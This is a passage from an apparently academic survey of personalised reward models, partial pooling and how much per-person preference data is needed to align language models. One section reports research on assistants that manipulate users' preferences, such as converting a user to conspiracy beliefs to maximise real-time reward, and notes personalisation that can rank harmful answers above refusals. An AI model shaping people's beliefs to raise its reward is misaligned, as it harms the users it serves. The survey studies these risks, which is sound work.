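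The worry about validity is much more serious for personalisation than for pooling, because a person-specific model cannot average out noise across many people. Suppose people with no view about length each make 19 comparisons between a longer and a shorter answer, roughly what Raj had for each PRISM participant. About 17% of them would pick the same kind of answer at least 13 times by chance, and would therefore seem to have a clear taste for long or short answers.

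Views formed on the spot cause a different problem, because they can depend on the instructions. Suppose Ben picks a cautious answer over a blunt one 90% of the time when the instructions stress safety, and 60% of the time when they stress helpfulness. If half of the comparisons use each set of instructions, a model fit only to Ben's choices predicts 75%, which is wrong under both. This is the same mistake as pooling two people with different preferences. A developer who records the instructions can include them as a feature and recover both figures, but must still decide which instructions best match the conditions in which Ben will use the assistant.

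A model with terms for the person, the context and the date can estimate all three effects together, so researchers don't have to check validity in a separate first stage. But Ghafouri and colleagues are right that ordinary preference data contain too few repeated items and too little variation in wording to estimate such a model. They suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

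One recommendation is to collect at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. With 20 repeats, the estimate for someone who agrees with themselves 80% of the time would have a margin of error of about 18 points. That is precise enough to distinguish them from someone answering at random, but not to make finer distinctions. Repeating 5% of the items for a PRISM participant with about 46 rated responses would give only two repeats.

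Asking people about their preferences again may also change their answers. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes eliciting preferences as an intervention in how they form. It cites research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their initial preference was weak. Some participants in the kidney studies may therefore have become more consistent because the researchers asked them repeatedly.

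### Which version of a person to follow

If Ana's answers vary randomly around a steady preference, a person-specific model should estimate that preference. If her preferences change, the developer has to choose between the old and new ones, and her choices alone may not show which are better. Keswani and colleagues give the example of participants who used fewer of the patients' details in later sessions. Their later choices are the better guide if they had worked out what mattered to them, but the earlier ones are better if they were tired. Keswani and colleagues therefore want developers to collect people's reasons as well as their choices.

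The problem is harder when the AI system causes the change in preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine that Alice asks an assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, then later asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise Alice's future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging healthy habits. Alice would end up satisfied with an outcome that might have horrified her earlier self.

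To analyse such cases, they let the reward function depend on the person's state of mind θ, which can change at each step and which the system can influence. They show that familiar training objectives already take a position on whose preferences count:

Real-time reward = R(step 0; θ₀) + R(step 1; θ₁) + R(step 2; θ₂) + …

Initial reward = R(step 0; θ₀) + R(step 1; θ₀) + R(step 2; θ₀) + …

The first objective scores each step by the person's preferences at that moment. A recommender system that maximises clicks over a long period does roughly this. The second scores every step by the person's original preferences. A developer who fits a reward model once and then trains a system on it is arguably using this second objective.

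In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob at first values seeing one at −100, but seeing one makes him a believer who values each later one at +100. Showing nothing is worth 0, while ten steps of conspiracy theories have a real-time reward of −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, so the policy that maximizes real-time reward converts Bob.

The initial reward for the same ten steps is −1,000, so a system maximizing it would leave Bob alone. But if the developer had fitted the reward model after Bob became a believer, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also describe a therapy chatbot that keeps encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought because its user endorsed them when the developer fitted the model.

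Making the system plan less far ahead removes some incentives to influence people but can create others. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system can't act in many settings. The mathematics alone doesn't determine which preference changes are acceptable, because the same numbers could also describe a Bob who hates reminders to exercise but would come to be glad of them.

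These difficulties don't favour pooling, because a pooled model also preserves the preferences annotators had when they made their choices, and an assistant trained on it can also change what its users want. Personalisation may increase that last risk, though, because a system with a good model of Bob could predict more precisely what would persuade him.

Repeated comparisons can show that Bob's preferences changed, but not whether the assistant caused it. A developer could estimate the assistant's average effect by giving it to a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers and comparing how preferences changed in each half. To learn whether the change was welcome, the developer would also have to ask people what kinds of influence they would accept, preferably before they start using the assistant.

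## Partial pooling and the measured gains from modelling individuals

Suppose Ana's preferences are steady, and the only problem is that a developer has very few of Ana's answers. The developer can rely on those answers, on everyone else's, or on a mixture of the two. Partial pooling estimates each person's parameters from such a mixture, and a short calculation gives the best proportions.

### How much weight to give one person's data

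In the simplest case, the developer wants to know the average score Ana gives to a certain kind of response, and has n of her ratings. People's true averages vary around the population mean with variance T. Each person's ratings vary around their own average with variance S, because of mood, inattention and the particular response. We assume the developer has enough data from other people to know the population mean almost exactly.

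Using the population mean for everyone gives an average squared error of T. Using only each person's own ratings gives an error of S/n, which is smaller than T once n exceeds S/T.

A mixture puts weight w on the person's own average and 1 − w on the population mean. The two sources of error are independent, so the expected squared error is

w² · S/n + (1 − w)² · T.

This is smallest when w = T / (T + S/n), and it then equals

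T(S/n) / (T + S/n).

That equals T times a fraction below 1, and also S/n times a fraction below 1, so the mixture beats both alternatives if the developer knows S and T.

Suppose ratings run from 0 to 100, people's average ratings have a standard deviation of 10 (variance T = 100), and each person's ratings have a standard deviation of 23 around their own average (variance S = 529).

| Ratings from the person | Error with the population mean | Error with the person's own average | Error with the mixture | Weight on the person's own average |
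|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 529 | 84.1 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 100 | 105.8 | 51.4 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 100 | 52.9 | 34.6 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 100 | 10.6 | 9.6 | 0.90 |

The person's own average becomes the better of the two simple options at the sixth rating, because S/T is 5.29. With fewer ratings, the population mean is better, even though people differ.

Comparisons carry less information than ratings, so the threshold can be higher. For a single either-or question, such as whether someone prefers the longer of two answers, n comparisons estimate the person's log-odds with a variance of about 4/n if the preference isn't strong. If people's log-odds have a standard deviation of 0.5, the variance between people, T, is 0.25, and a person's own choices give a better estimate than the pooled average only after 16 comparisons. If ten features share that variation equally, the threshold rises to 160 comparisons,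 while PRISM participants supplied about 19 each.

The formula describes the average over people, and some individuals would do better with one of the simple options. With ten ratings each and normally distributed averages, the 39% of people within about 5 points of the population mean would have a lower expected error if the developer used that mean. The 11% who are more than about 16 points away would do better with their own average, because the mixture pulls their estimates too far towards the population mean. The developer can't tell in advance exactly who these people are.

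### Generous and strict raters in PRISM

Raj applied partial pooling to PRISM's ratings. The method, called per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage (PEBS), starts from an ordinary pooled reward model and never retrains it. For each rater j it fits a straight line,

rating = αⱼ · (reward model's score) + βⱼ,

where the baseline βⱼ is high for generous raters and the slope αⱼ is high for raters who spread their scores out. It then pulls each rater's slope and baseline towards the population's, with weights of the form above. To estimate T, it takes the variance of the raters' fitted values and subtracts the part that sampling error would produce, much like the earlier correction to the spread of people's mood correlations.

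Raj used 1,394 raters with at least six ratings each, and tested the predictions on ratings held out from the same people.

| How the method converts reward scores into ratings | Typical error on held-out ratings |
|---|---|
| No conversion fitted | 27.13 |
| One line for everybody (pooled) | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater (person-specific) | 23.73 |
| Partially pooled lines (PEBS) | 23.33 |

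PEBS reduces the pooled error by 8.6%. This looks modest partly because the error in predicting a single rating includes noise that knowing the rater's average cannot remove. In the worked example with ten ratings, adding S to each error and taking the square root gives 25.1, 24.1 and 23.7, although the mixture estimates the person's average almost three times as well as the population mean does. The example's variances are close to Raj's estimates for PRISM, which are a variance of 116 for the baselines and a standard deviation of 23.5 for the residuals. PEBS lowers the squared error by roughly 107, so it probably removes most of the error from differences in baseline.

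Partial pooling does not improve predictions of which response someone prefers. Suppose the reward model scores response A at 1 and response B at 0.5. A generous rater with a slope of 5 and a baseline of 80 should rate them 85 and 82.5, and a strict rater with a slope of 10 and a baseline of 30 should rate them 40 and 35. Both rate A higher, as would any rater with a positive slope. Only one of the 1,394 raters had a negative slope after shrinkage, and the pooled and partially pooled versions both identified the preferred response in 68.34% of pairs.

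Most of the gain comes from correcting for how people use the scale. Adjusting only the baselines reduces the error by 7.5%, while adjusting only the slopes reduces it by 0.7%. The gain from baselines remains when Raj scrambles the reward model's scores, so it doesn't depend on those scores containing any information about the responses. Pairwise comparisons already cancel baselines, so a developer who trains on comparisons gains nothing from this part of the correction. On MultiPref, where annotators state on a five-point scale which of two responses they prefer, PEBS reduced the error by only 0.5%. Raj's formula had predicted 18%, a miss he attributes to its assumption that ratings are normally distributed.

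Slopes could still matter in training, because the Bradley–Terry loss depends on the size of the gap between two scores. PEBS lowered that loss by 5.7% on average, but hardly changed it for the typical pair. Raj attributes the average gain to a minority of raters with unusual baselines. But a rater's baseline cancels out when the same rater judges both responses, so the gain more likely comes from the slopes.

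Raj also used the corrected scores to relabel preference pairs and trained new models on those pairs. Accuracy on pairs from people outside the training set rose by 9 points for one base model and 13 for another, and these gains can't have come from information about those people's individual tastes.

Grouping raters by demographics would not have been a good substitute for modelling each one. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or fluency in English predicted a rater's slope or baseline. After correction for multiple tests, only the link between gender and baseline remained, and gender explained 1.8% of the variance. This result is about how raters use the scale, so demographic groups might still differ in what they prefer.

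With Raj's variance estimates, the simple formula predicts that fitting a person's own data should beat pooling after about five ratings, but the separate lines only broke even with the pooled line at about 20. A line has two parameters, and when the reward model gives a rater's few responses similar scores, the fitted slope can be far off. PEBS was worse than the pooled line at around three ratings and overtook it at five. It would not have been worse at three if the variances were known, but PEBS has to estimate them.

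The gain fell from 8.6% to 5.9% when Raj held out whole conversations instead of random ratings, presumably because ratings from the same conversation resemble one another. PEBS also made predictions worse for 28% of raters. Shrinkage is strongest for people with few ratings, so if members of a minority tend to supply fewer ratings, PEBS will make them look more typical than they are. Raj recommends checking for this wherever rare but extreme preferences matter.

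### What the personalised designs let people share

To predict that Ana prefers short answers and Ben long ones, a model has to let the ranking of answers vary between people while still learning from everyone's data. Fitting a separate linear function of a shared score for each person is not enough. The main designs differ in what they treat as common to everyone.

A cluster or mixture model assumes there are a few types of people, each with its own reward function. The developer only has to learn which type a new person belongs to, which can take very little data. Suppose half the population picks the longer answer 80% of the time and the other half picks it 20% of the time. Each time a new user picks the longer answer, the odds that they belong to the first type quadruple, so three such choices in a row bring them to 64 to 1. In Raj's comparison on PRISM, a method called P-GenRM, which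 sorts users into learned prototypes, reduced the error on held-out conversations by 8.1%, compared with 5.9% for PEBS.

The weakness of clusters is that some people may not belong to any of them. Someone who is indifferent to length usually won't split 100 comparisons evenly. A typical result is 54 choices of one kind of answer and 46 of the other, a surplus of eight. The model then puts the odds at 65,536 to 1 that this person belongs to one type rather than the other, and predicts that they will choose the longer answer 80% or 20% of the time, when the true rate is 50%. Collecting more of their choices would usually make the odds more extreme without correcting the prediction.

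*LoRe*, a method by Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), gives people more room to differ. It learns a small set of reward functions from everyone's data, and each person's reward is a weighted average of them:

r(person, response) = w₁·r₁(response) + w₂·r₂(response) + …

If the shared functions happened to measure brevity, warmth and caution, Ana's weights might be 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The weights add up to 1, so fitting a new user requires estimating only two numbers. But if Ana cares about something none of the functions measures, such as British spelling, no choice of weights will capture it.

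In variational preference learning, which Poddar, Wan and colleagues introduced in 2024, each person has a vector of hidden traits that the reward model takes as an extra input. A second network estimates this vector, and the uncertainty of the estimate, from some of the person's past comparisons. Training penalises estimates that stray from a common distribution, so estimates for people with few comparisons stay close to the average, much as under shrinkage. The personalised model in *PRISM-X* also learned vectors for each user, but fitted them directly to that user's data.

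A language model can also predict a person's next choice from some of their past choices, given in the prompt, with no change to its parameters. This resembles partial pooling, with the model's general predictions in place of the population mean. But nobody sets the weight on the person's own data, and it may be far from the best weight.

In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) prove that this kind of inference can fail. They study a very simple, single-layer transformer, the type of network behind language models. It averages a new person's comparisons into a summary and multiplies that summary by a fixed matrix learned in training. For some populations, its predictions about some people stay wrong even after unlimited examples.

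The reason is that the summary doesn't grow in proportion to the person's preference. With a single feature that always differs by one unit, someone whose true weight is θ produces a summary of tanh(θ/2). This is 0.46 for a weight of 1 and 0.96 for a weight of 4. To recover the first person's weight, the network has to multiply the summary by 2.16, which gives the second person a weight of 2.09 instead of 4. It then predicts that the second person picks their favoured response 89% of the time, when they actually pick it 98%.

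Sun and colleagues conclude that such adaptation is impossible from comparisons alone, "even with expressive transformer architectures", which is a stronger claim than they prove. Ordinary logistic regression would recover both people's weights from the same data, so the limit comes from their one-layer network. Their remedy is to record how long each person takes to answer, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. Response times could be useful even where they aren't strictly needed, because they add information to each comparison.

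### Thirty-two annotators and the majority label

A personalised model can beat a weak baseline without being very useful. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 4,200 judgments from 32 trained annotators on pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. Some annotators judged which response was more helpful, some judged which was more harmless, and ten did both. Annotators could also answer "neutral". The researchers put up to eight of an annotator's past judgments into a language model's prompt and had the model predict that annotator's answers to 60 other items.

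Without any examples, the models matched individual annotators 45% of the time on harmlessness and 50% on helpfulness. Averaged over all settings, personal examples raised these rates to 48% and 51%. Examples from a different annotator produced rates 3 points lower on harmlessness and 4 points lower on helpfulness than the person's own examples, so the models learned something specific to the person.

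Each item had three annotators. The next table covers the items on which at least two of them agreed.

| Prediction for each annotator | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| The majority label | 79.8% | 76.7% |
| Another annotator's label | about 60% | about 53% |
| The personalised model | 49.0% | 52.7% |
| The annotator's own commonest label | 50.2% | 46.4% |
| The commonest label overall | 45.1% | 34.3% |

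The majority label wins easily, but the comparison is unfair because the majority includes the label it is supposed to predict. The second row is a fairer test, and we can work it out from the first. On harmlessness, annotators dissented from the majority 20.2% of the time. Only one of the three can dissent on any item, so about 61% of the items were two-to-one splits and 39% were unanimous. A colleague's label matches on every unanimous item and on a third of the splits, or about 60% in total. That is 11 points better than the personalised model on harmlessness and about the same on helpfulness. (It would be somewhat lower if the table included items on which all three annotators disagreed.)

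These figures suggest that what other people think of a response is at least as informative about Ana's opinion as eight of her earlier judgments. They don't show that a pooled model would beat a personalised one, because a developer wouldn't have a colleague's label for a newly written response, and a pooled reward model would predict that label with some error.

When an annotator dissents from the majority, He and colleagues' method gives that annotator's exact label in about 36% of cases, compared with 33% for random guessing among three labels. They stress the comparison with a majority prediction, which is always wrong in these cases by definition. The dissenting cases in which the model also departed from the majority provide slightly better evidence. In those, it chose the annotator's label 62% of the time on harmlessness and 63% on helpfulness, compared with 50% by chance.

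Some of the difference between annotators again comes from how they use the scale. People answered "neutral" 44% of the time on harmlessness, while the models without examples did so at most 2% of the time. Among the ten annotators who did both tasks, those who chose "neutral" more often on one tended to do so on the other (correlation 0.73).

Adding the annotators' own explanations, recorded while they watched a replay of their work, helped most. The explanations took about five minutes per item, compared with one minute for the judgment itself. Of the 64 settings they tried, He and colleagues recommend Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and explanations, which reached 58% on harmlessness and 56% on helpfulness. Logs of mouse movements and scrolling mostly made predictions worse. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones might predict better from the same examples.

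### Privacy choices

Newer models did better on a different task. In *CIDER*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 169 people about 60 situations in which someone shares private information. Most participants judged ten situations. In one situation, John tells Emily about a traumatic experience of his friend Michael, who is competing with her for a job. Participants saw nine versions of each message, which varied in how much detail they gave and how clearly they identified the person concerned. They said whether they would be comfortable with each version.

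GPT-5.4 predicted 62% of these answers correctly with no information about the participant, and 72% when given the participant's answers to six earlier situations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 61% to 72%. The small model Llama 3.1 8B gained only about 3 points from the same history, so the benefit depends heavily on the model.

Guo and colleagues also compared GPT-5.4's personal predictions with the average answer of the other participants who had judged the same situation. The personal prediction was closer to the truth in 68% of 636 cases, tied in 4% and was further away in 28%. This comparison favours the personal prediction, because the group averages came from only a handful of people and are fractions, whereas each person answers yes or no. If 70% of the others say yes, the average is off by 0.3 for someone who says yes and by 0.7 for someone who says no. Its average error over the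 whole group is 0.42, while predicting "yes" for everyone would give an average error of 0.3.

The result probably also holds against a majority vote, which is a fairer comparison. Two participants in the same situation gave the same answer 59% of the time. If every message divided people 71 to 29, two random people would agree 0.71² + 0.29² = 59% of the time, and a majority vote would be right for 71% of people. If some messages were more divisive than others but average agreement were the same, the majority vote would be less accurate. GPT-5.4's 72% therefore at least matches the highest accuracy a majority vote could reach, and GPT-5.4 did not need other people's opinions of the message, as a vote would.

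It is less clear how much of this requires a language model. A participant's answers in two different situations agreed 64% of the time, so copying their answers from a single past situation would beat the models given no history. Predicting their usual answer to messages with the same level of detail and identification should do better still. The paper's simple baselines, which always answer yes, always answer no or guess at random, don't use the person's history. Each participant gave all their answers in one session of about 12 minutes, so the study can't show whether the predictions would hold a month later.

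### Twenty choices about kidneys

The clearest sign that a model fitted to one person alone can work comes from a task with very few features. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) used an earlier dataset in which 132 people each chose between two patients 40 times. The patients differed only in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. For each respondent, the researchers fitted a decision tree and a small neural network to 20 choices and tested them on the other 20. They also trained pooled versions on everyone's first 30 choices and tested those on the last ten. In a second version of the task, respondents could also choose to flip a coin.

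| Model | Two options | With a coin flip as a third option |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, pooled | 77.6% | 64.4% |
| Decision tree, person-specific | 76.6% | 71.1% |
| Neural network, pooled | 76.6% | 66.6% |
| Neural network, person-specific | 82.4% | 76.1% |

With two options, the person-specific network was about 6 points more accurate than the pooled one, while the person-specific tree was 1 point less accurate. Because the data were split differently, small gaps like the tree's are hard to interpret. Still, the person-specific models did at least roughly as well with 20 choices each as the pooled ones did with almost 4,000 in total. In the larger kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, person-specific networks also made fewer errors than a pooled model, though their architectures differed.

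The advantage of person-specific models was larger when respondents could flip a coin. One likely reason is that people differ in how readily they use that option, as the annotators did with "neutral". A pooled model must assign everyone the same tendency to flip, but 20 choices are enough to show that someone never flips.

Dickerson and colleagues also showed eight language models the same 20 choices and had them predict the rest. Their accuracy ranged from 51% to 64%, and several did worse than they had with no examples. A small network fitted to the same choices reached 82%, so the choices contained enough information for better predictions. The language models were older than those in the privacy study, so their poor results may reflect their own limitations more than those of learning from examples in general.

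Twenty choices are unlikely to be as informative about a person's preferences between chatbot responses as they were in the kidney task, because the responses differ in many more than three ways. A developer could make the problem more like the kidney task by using a pooled model to describe each response with a few features, then estimating only the person's weights on them. *LoRe* does essentially this. Partial pooling would probably have helped in the kidney task as well, but Dickerson and colleagues didn't test it.

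### Simulated users

All four studies predicted real people's answers. Much research on personalised reward models instead uses simulated users, such as a language model assigned a persona or a formula that scores short answers higher. Simulation lets researchers check a method against preferences they know exactly, and it costs very little.

Simulation also tends to exaggerate the benefits of modelling individuals. In the formula for partial pooling, a simulated user who follows a fixed rule has a small S, and a researcher who gives users opposing rules creates a large T. If S were 50 instead of 529 in the worked example, a single rating from a person would be a better guide than the population mean. Real annotators contradict themselves, which raises S, and agree with one another about a lot, which lowers T.

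Raj's results show a similar contrast, between rating categories and real raters. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Raj treated its five rating categories, such as correctness and verbosity, as if they were five raters. PEBS reduced the error by 18% there, about twice the reduction among PRISM's real raters. Verbosity and correctness are different quantities, so it isn't surprising that they need different lines, and Raj doesn't claim that this result is about people.

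In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared eight personalisation methods on three preference datasets, some of them with simulated users. When users disagreed strongly, the choice of method could change performance by up to 36%. This fits the formula, since strong disagreement means a large T. So a gain measured among users with opposing preferences poorly predicts the gain in a population that mostly agrees.

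### What personalisation can cost

Dong and colleagues also found that personalisation could worsen a model's safety by up to 20%. A plausible explanation is that a few comparisons don't show where a person's preference stops applying. Someone who always prefers the more direct of two answers may teach the model to score any direct answer above a refusal, including one that explains how to make a weapon. Shrinking each person's parameters towards the population's would limit this, but only if the population's preferences are safe.

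In the privacy study, giving a model a participant's past decisions sometimes improved its accuracy but increased the more harmful kind of error. For detailed messages that partly identified someone, GPT-5.4 without any history almost always predicted that the participant would object. It wrongly predicted consent for only 3% of the messages participants rejected, but wrongly predicted objections to 93% of those they accepted. With six past situations, wrong predictions of consent rose to 22% and wrong predictions of objection fell to 48%. An assistant that acted on the personalised predictions would be more useful to people who don't mind sharing, but would reveal information against the wishes of many more of those who do. Personalisation reduced both kinds of error for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in all nine versions of the message, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

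## When individual-level modelling is statistically necessary

Individual data are desirable when they make an estimate more accurate. They are statistically necessary only when the quantity a developer wants isn't identifiable from any amount of anonymous preference data. A developer can prove this by finding two populations that would produce exactly the same anonymous choices but differ in that quantity, because no method could estimate it correctly for both populations from those choices alone.

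Learning Ana's tastes requires a dataset that records which comparisons are hers. How much weight to give her 19 comparisons relative to everyone else's then affects the error of the estimate. Some other purposes require knowing that two choices came from the same person, but not a model of that person.

### The argument for necessity

The usual argument is that developers have to model individuals because people's preferences differ, the pooled model matches no one's, and the intended use requires claims that are true of individuals.

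People surely differ, but how much they differ matters. Suppose half of the annotators pick response A over response B 77% of the time and the other half 57% of the time. The pooled probability of 67% is wrong for everybody. But A is still the best guess for every annotator, and it is right 67% of the time overall, so knowing which half an annotator belongs to doesn't improve the guesses. If the two halves instead pick A 97% and 37% of the time, the pooled probability is still 67%, but guessing A for the first half and B for the second is right 80% of the time.

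The case for individual data does not depend on whether the pooled model matches anyone. If the model matches Cleo, who is indifferent, it is still no use to Ana and Ben, so the case is just as strong. And a model that matches nobody can predict the population's choices perfectly, as in the example with three lengths of summary, so the lack of a match is not in itself a reason to collect individual data.

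The remaining factor, the intended use, decides most cases. The argument also depends on the unstated premise that no method less demanding than modelling each person would establish the truth in question.

### Predicting what share of people will choose an option

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) ask what the rows of a preference dataset (prompt, chosen response, rejected response) contain before anyone assumes a model. They answer that the rows contain the probability, for each prompt and pair of responses, that one response beats the other. With enough pooled data, a developer could find this probability by counting.

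A Bradley–Terry model can reproduce these shares only if each response can be assigned a positive number h such that the odds of A beating B equal h(A)/h(B). The odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must then multiply to 1. In the earlier cycle, where two-thirds of people preferred each response to the next, each of these odds is 2 and the product is 8. The model can then only approximate the shares, and Pukdee and colleagues show that the fit gives more weight to pairs that come up more often. The remedy is a more flexible pooled model, such as one that takes both responses as input and outputs a probability, which can be fitted without annotator identities.

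They also prove that the shares always fit a Bradley–Terry model if the chosen and rejected responses come independently from two separate sources. A developer creates such data by marking every response from a strong model as chosen and every response from a weak one as rejected. A perfect fit to this data is not evidence about how people choose.

If a tenth of the annotators supply half of the comparisons, anonymous data give the share of choices rather than the share of people. The developer can avoid this by limiting how many comparisons each person contributes, which requires tracking annotators during collection but not modelling them.

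### Ranking responses by average reward

A developer who must pick one behaviour for everyone may want the response with the highest average reward. Shirali and colleagues give a reason for this target. Adding ten points to all of Ana's rewards changes none of her choices, so it shouldn't change the group's ranking either. They prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards pass this test, and equal weighting is the natural choice. A rule that maximises the worst-off person's reward fails this test because the ten points could change who is worst off. Someone who prefers that rule needs a measure of welfare that comparisons can't provide, even with unlimited data from every individual.

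Anonymous data do not determine even the average reward. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, two equally common types pick A with probabilities 2/3 + τ and 2/3 − τ, so the anonymous data show A getting two-thirds of the choices whatever τ is. But the average reward gap in favour of A is 0.73 if τ is 0.1 and 1.41 if τ is 0.3.

A is ahead in both cases, but the order can also reverse. In another of their examples, 90% of people slightly prefer A, with a gap of 0.5, and the other 10% find it offensive, with a gap of −10.5. A wins 56% of the choices, but the average gap is −0.6, which favours B. A population in which everyone has a gap of 0.24 would also choose A 56% of the time, but its average favours A, so the choice rate alone doesn't determine which option has the higher average.

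Their general proof shows that the problem extends beyond such examples. Suppose the members of any population become 1% of a new one, with their rewards multiplied by 100, and the other 99% are indifferent to everything. The average rewards are the same as before, but at least 99% of the labels are now coin flips. With one in a million and a factor of a million, the data are even closer to pure coin flips. Since this works for populations with any ranking, no method can be guaranteed to beat guessing with an amount of data that depends only on the average rewards.

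So this goal does require something more than anonymous choices. It may not require much more.

### Two labels from the same person

Suppose each annotator judges the pair twice, and the two answers are independent apart from the person's preference. If everyone picks A two-thirds of the time, 44% of people pick it both times. If the two types have probabilities of 97% and 37%, 53% do. In general,

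variance of people's probabilities = (share who pick A twice) − (share of choices for A)².

Shirali and colleagues use this to estimate the variance V of people's reward gaps, by dividing the variance of the probabilities by the squared slope of the Bradley–Terry curve at the average gap m. They then correct the predicted share for the curve's bend:

share of choices for A ≈ σ(m) + ½ · σ″(m) · V.

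DPO's usual loss in effect leaves out the second term. Solving the corrected equation for m in their two-type example gives these results.

| How often the two types pick A | Share who pick A twice | Estimated average gap | True average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66.7% and 66.7% | 44.4% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 76.7% and 56.7% | 45.4% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 86.7% and 46.7% | 48.4% | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 96.7% and 36.7% | 53.4% | No sensible solution | 1.41 |

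The correction works very well for moderate differences and breaks down for large ones, which are the cases where it would matter most.

Annotators don't have to judge the same pair twice. Shirali and colleagues train a second model on the labels that each person gave to different pairs. The model predicts how likely one person is to give a particular combination of answers, and they apply it to two copies of the same pair. This helps with datasets like PRISM, which links each person's ratings but has few repeats, though the estimate depends on how well the second model extrapolates.

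A ranking of three responses also provides linked choices, since it contains three comparisons by one person. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) argue in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* for using such ternary preferences instead of binary ones when annotators differ in ways the data don't record.

### When two labels aren't enough

With two labels per person, we can estimate the mean and variance of people's probabilities of picking A, but different populations can have the same mean and variance. Suppose 20% of people in one population pick A 90% of the time and the other 80% pick it 40% of the time. In a second population, 20% pick A 10% of the time and 80% pick it 60% of the time. In both, A gets half of the choices and 29% of people pick it both times. But the average reward gap is +0.12 in the first population and −0.12 in the second.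 With a third label from each person, we could distinguish the populations, because 20% of people in the first would pick A all three times, compared with 17% in the second.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, prove that this pattern continues for any fixed number of repeats. There are always two populations that those repeats can't distinguish and whose average gaps have opposite signs. But the difference between such populations shrinks quickly as the repeats increase. Each time the smallest gap that a developer wants to detect shrinks tenfold, the developer needs to add only a roughly constant number of repeats, but needs about a hundred times as many people.

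One of their methods rests on a simple identity. Ask a person the same question until the answer changes. If they began with A and picked it L times in a row, record

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/L,

and record the negative of this if they began with B. For a single person the result is very noisy, but its expected value is exactly their log-odds of choosing A. Averaged over many people, it converges on the average reward gap without estimating anybody's preferences accurately.

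Aiyer and Shao cap the number of questions and stop at random points, correcting for the early stops. In simulations, this method averaged between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per person and task, though some people had to answer many more. For comparison, an early dataset from Arena, the public leaderboard, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and those were rarely about the same question.

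The mathematics assumes that repeated answers are independent. But people remember their earlier answers and may repeat them to be consistent, which would make preferences look stronger and differences between people look larger. Spacing out the repeated questions helps, but it also leaves more time for people's preferences to change.

### Response times

A developer can also learn how strong a preference is from response times, without asking anyone twice. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence until the total reaches a threshold for A or for B. The stronger the preference, the faster the total moves towards one of the thresholds. Without the response times, the choices follow a Bradley–Terry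 model.

In the example with the offensive response, the model implies that the offended 10% would decide in about a fifth of the time the others take on average, so their votes would stand out even though each person voted once. Echenique and colleagues prove that an average of the choices, weighted by a function of response time, converges on the average preference, even if every annotator is anonymous and makes a single choice. But the method needs a common threshold, which it estimates from the response times, mainly the fastest ones.

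The response-time method was tested on data from 98 people who had chosen between a smaller immediate reward and a larger one delayed by up to a year. The target was the average of 98 separate Bradley–Terry fits. Using 5,000 choices with the names removed, the response-time method came within about 4 degrees of the target's direction, and an ordinary pooled fit came within about 6 or 7. The response-time method did better, but the ordinary fit was already close, and the task had only two features.

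Comparing chatbot responses is harder because annotators spend most of their time reading, so one who reads carefully could look indifferent. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for reading time and for differences in caution, but standard preference datasets don't record response times, so nobody can yet check how well the method works on them.

### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues use no extra data but assume that people's departures from the average reward are symmetric, so liking an option 2 points more than average is as common as liking it 2 points less. In every pair, the majority then prefers the option with the higher average reward. If options A and B have the same average reward, symmetry makes the vote a tie, and raising everyone's reward for A by the same amount tips the vote towards A.

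The developer can therefore look for scores that agree with as many individual choices as possible. This method is called the sign estimator because it uses only the sign of each score gap. The usual loss also depends on the size of the gaps. Disagreement shrinks the gaps by different amounts on different pairs, so an ordinary fit can misjudge the relative importance of features even when the symmetry assumption holds. However, halving the sign estimator's error takes about eight times as much data, while a well-specified model usually needs four times as much.

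Aouad and colleagues compared the sign estimator with the standard estimator on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 questions. GPT-4o-mini supplied their preferences over 43,834 pairs. The angle between the estimated weights and the true average was 63 degrees with the standard estimator and 41 with the sign estimator. The share of pairs ranked differently from the true average was about 12% and 8%, respectively. The sign estimator also did better than a method that used annotators' identities to sort them into two, three or five groups. These results are encouraging because the simulated preferences weren't constructed to be symmetric.

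Symmetry is a natural assumption for matters like length or formality, where tastes plausibly spread out on both sides of an average, but a poor one when most people mildly like something and a few can't stand it. With the offensive response, the sign estimator would follow the 56% majority, as an ordinary fit does. No one could detect this mistake from anonymous choices, because a symmetric population in which everyone has a gap of 0.24 would make the same choices.

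### Why separate rewards can still be the better route

Suppose a developer knows every annotator's type and has one person of each type judge every pair, which provides far more information than two linked labels. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO can then find the best policy for the average reward, but only inefficiently.

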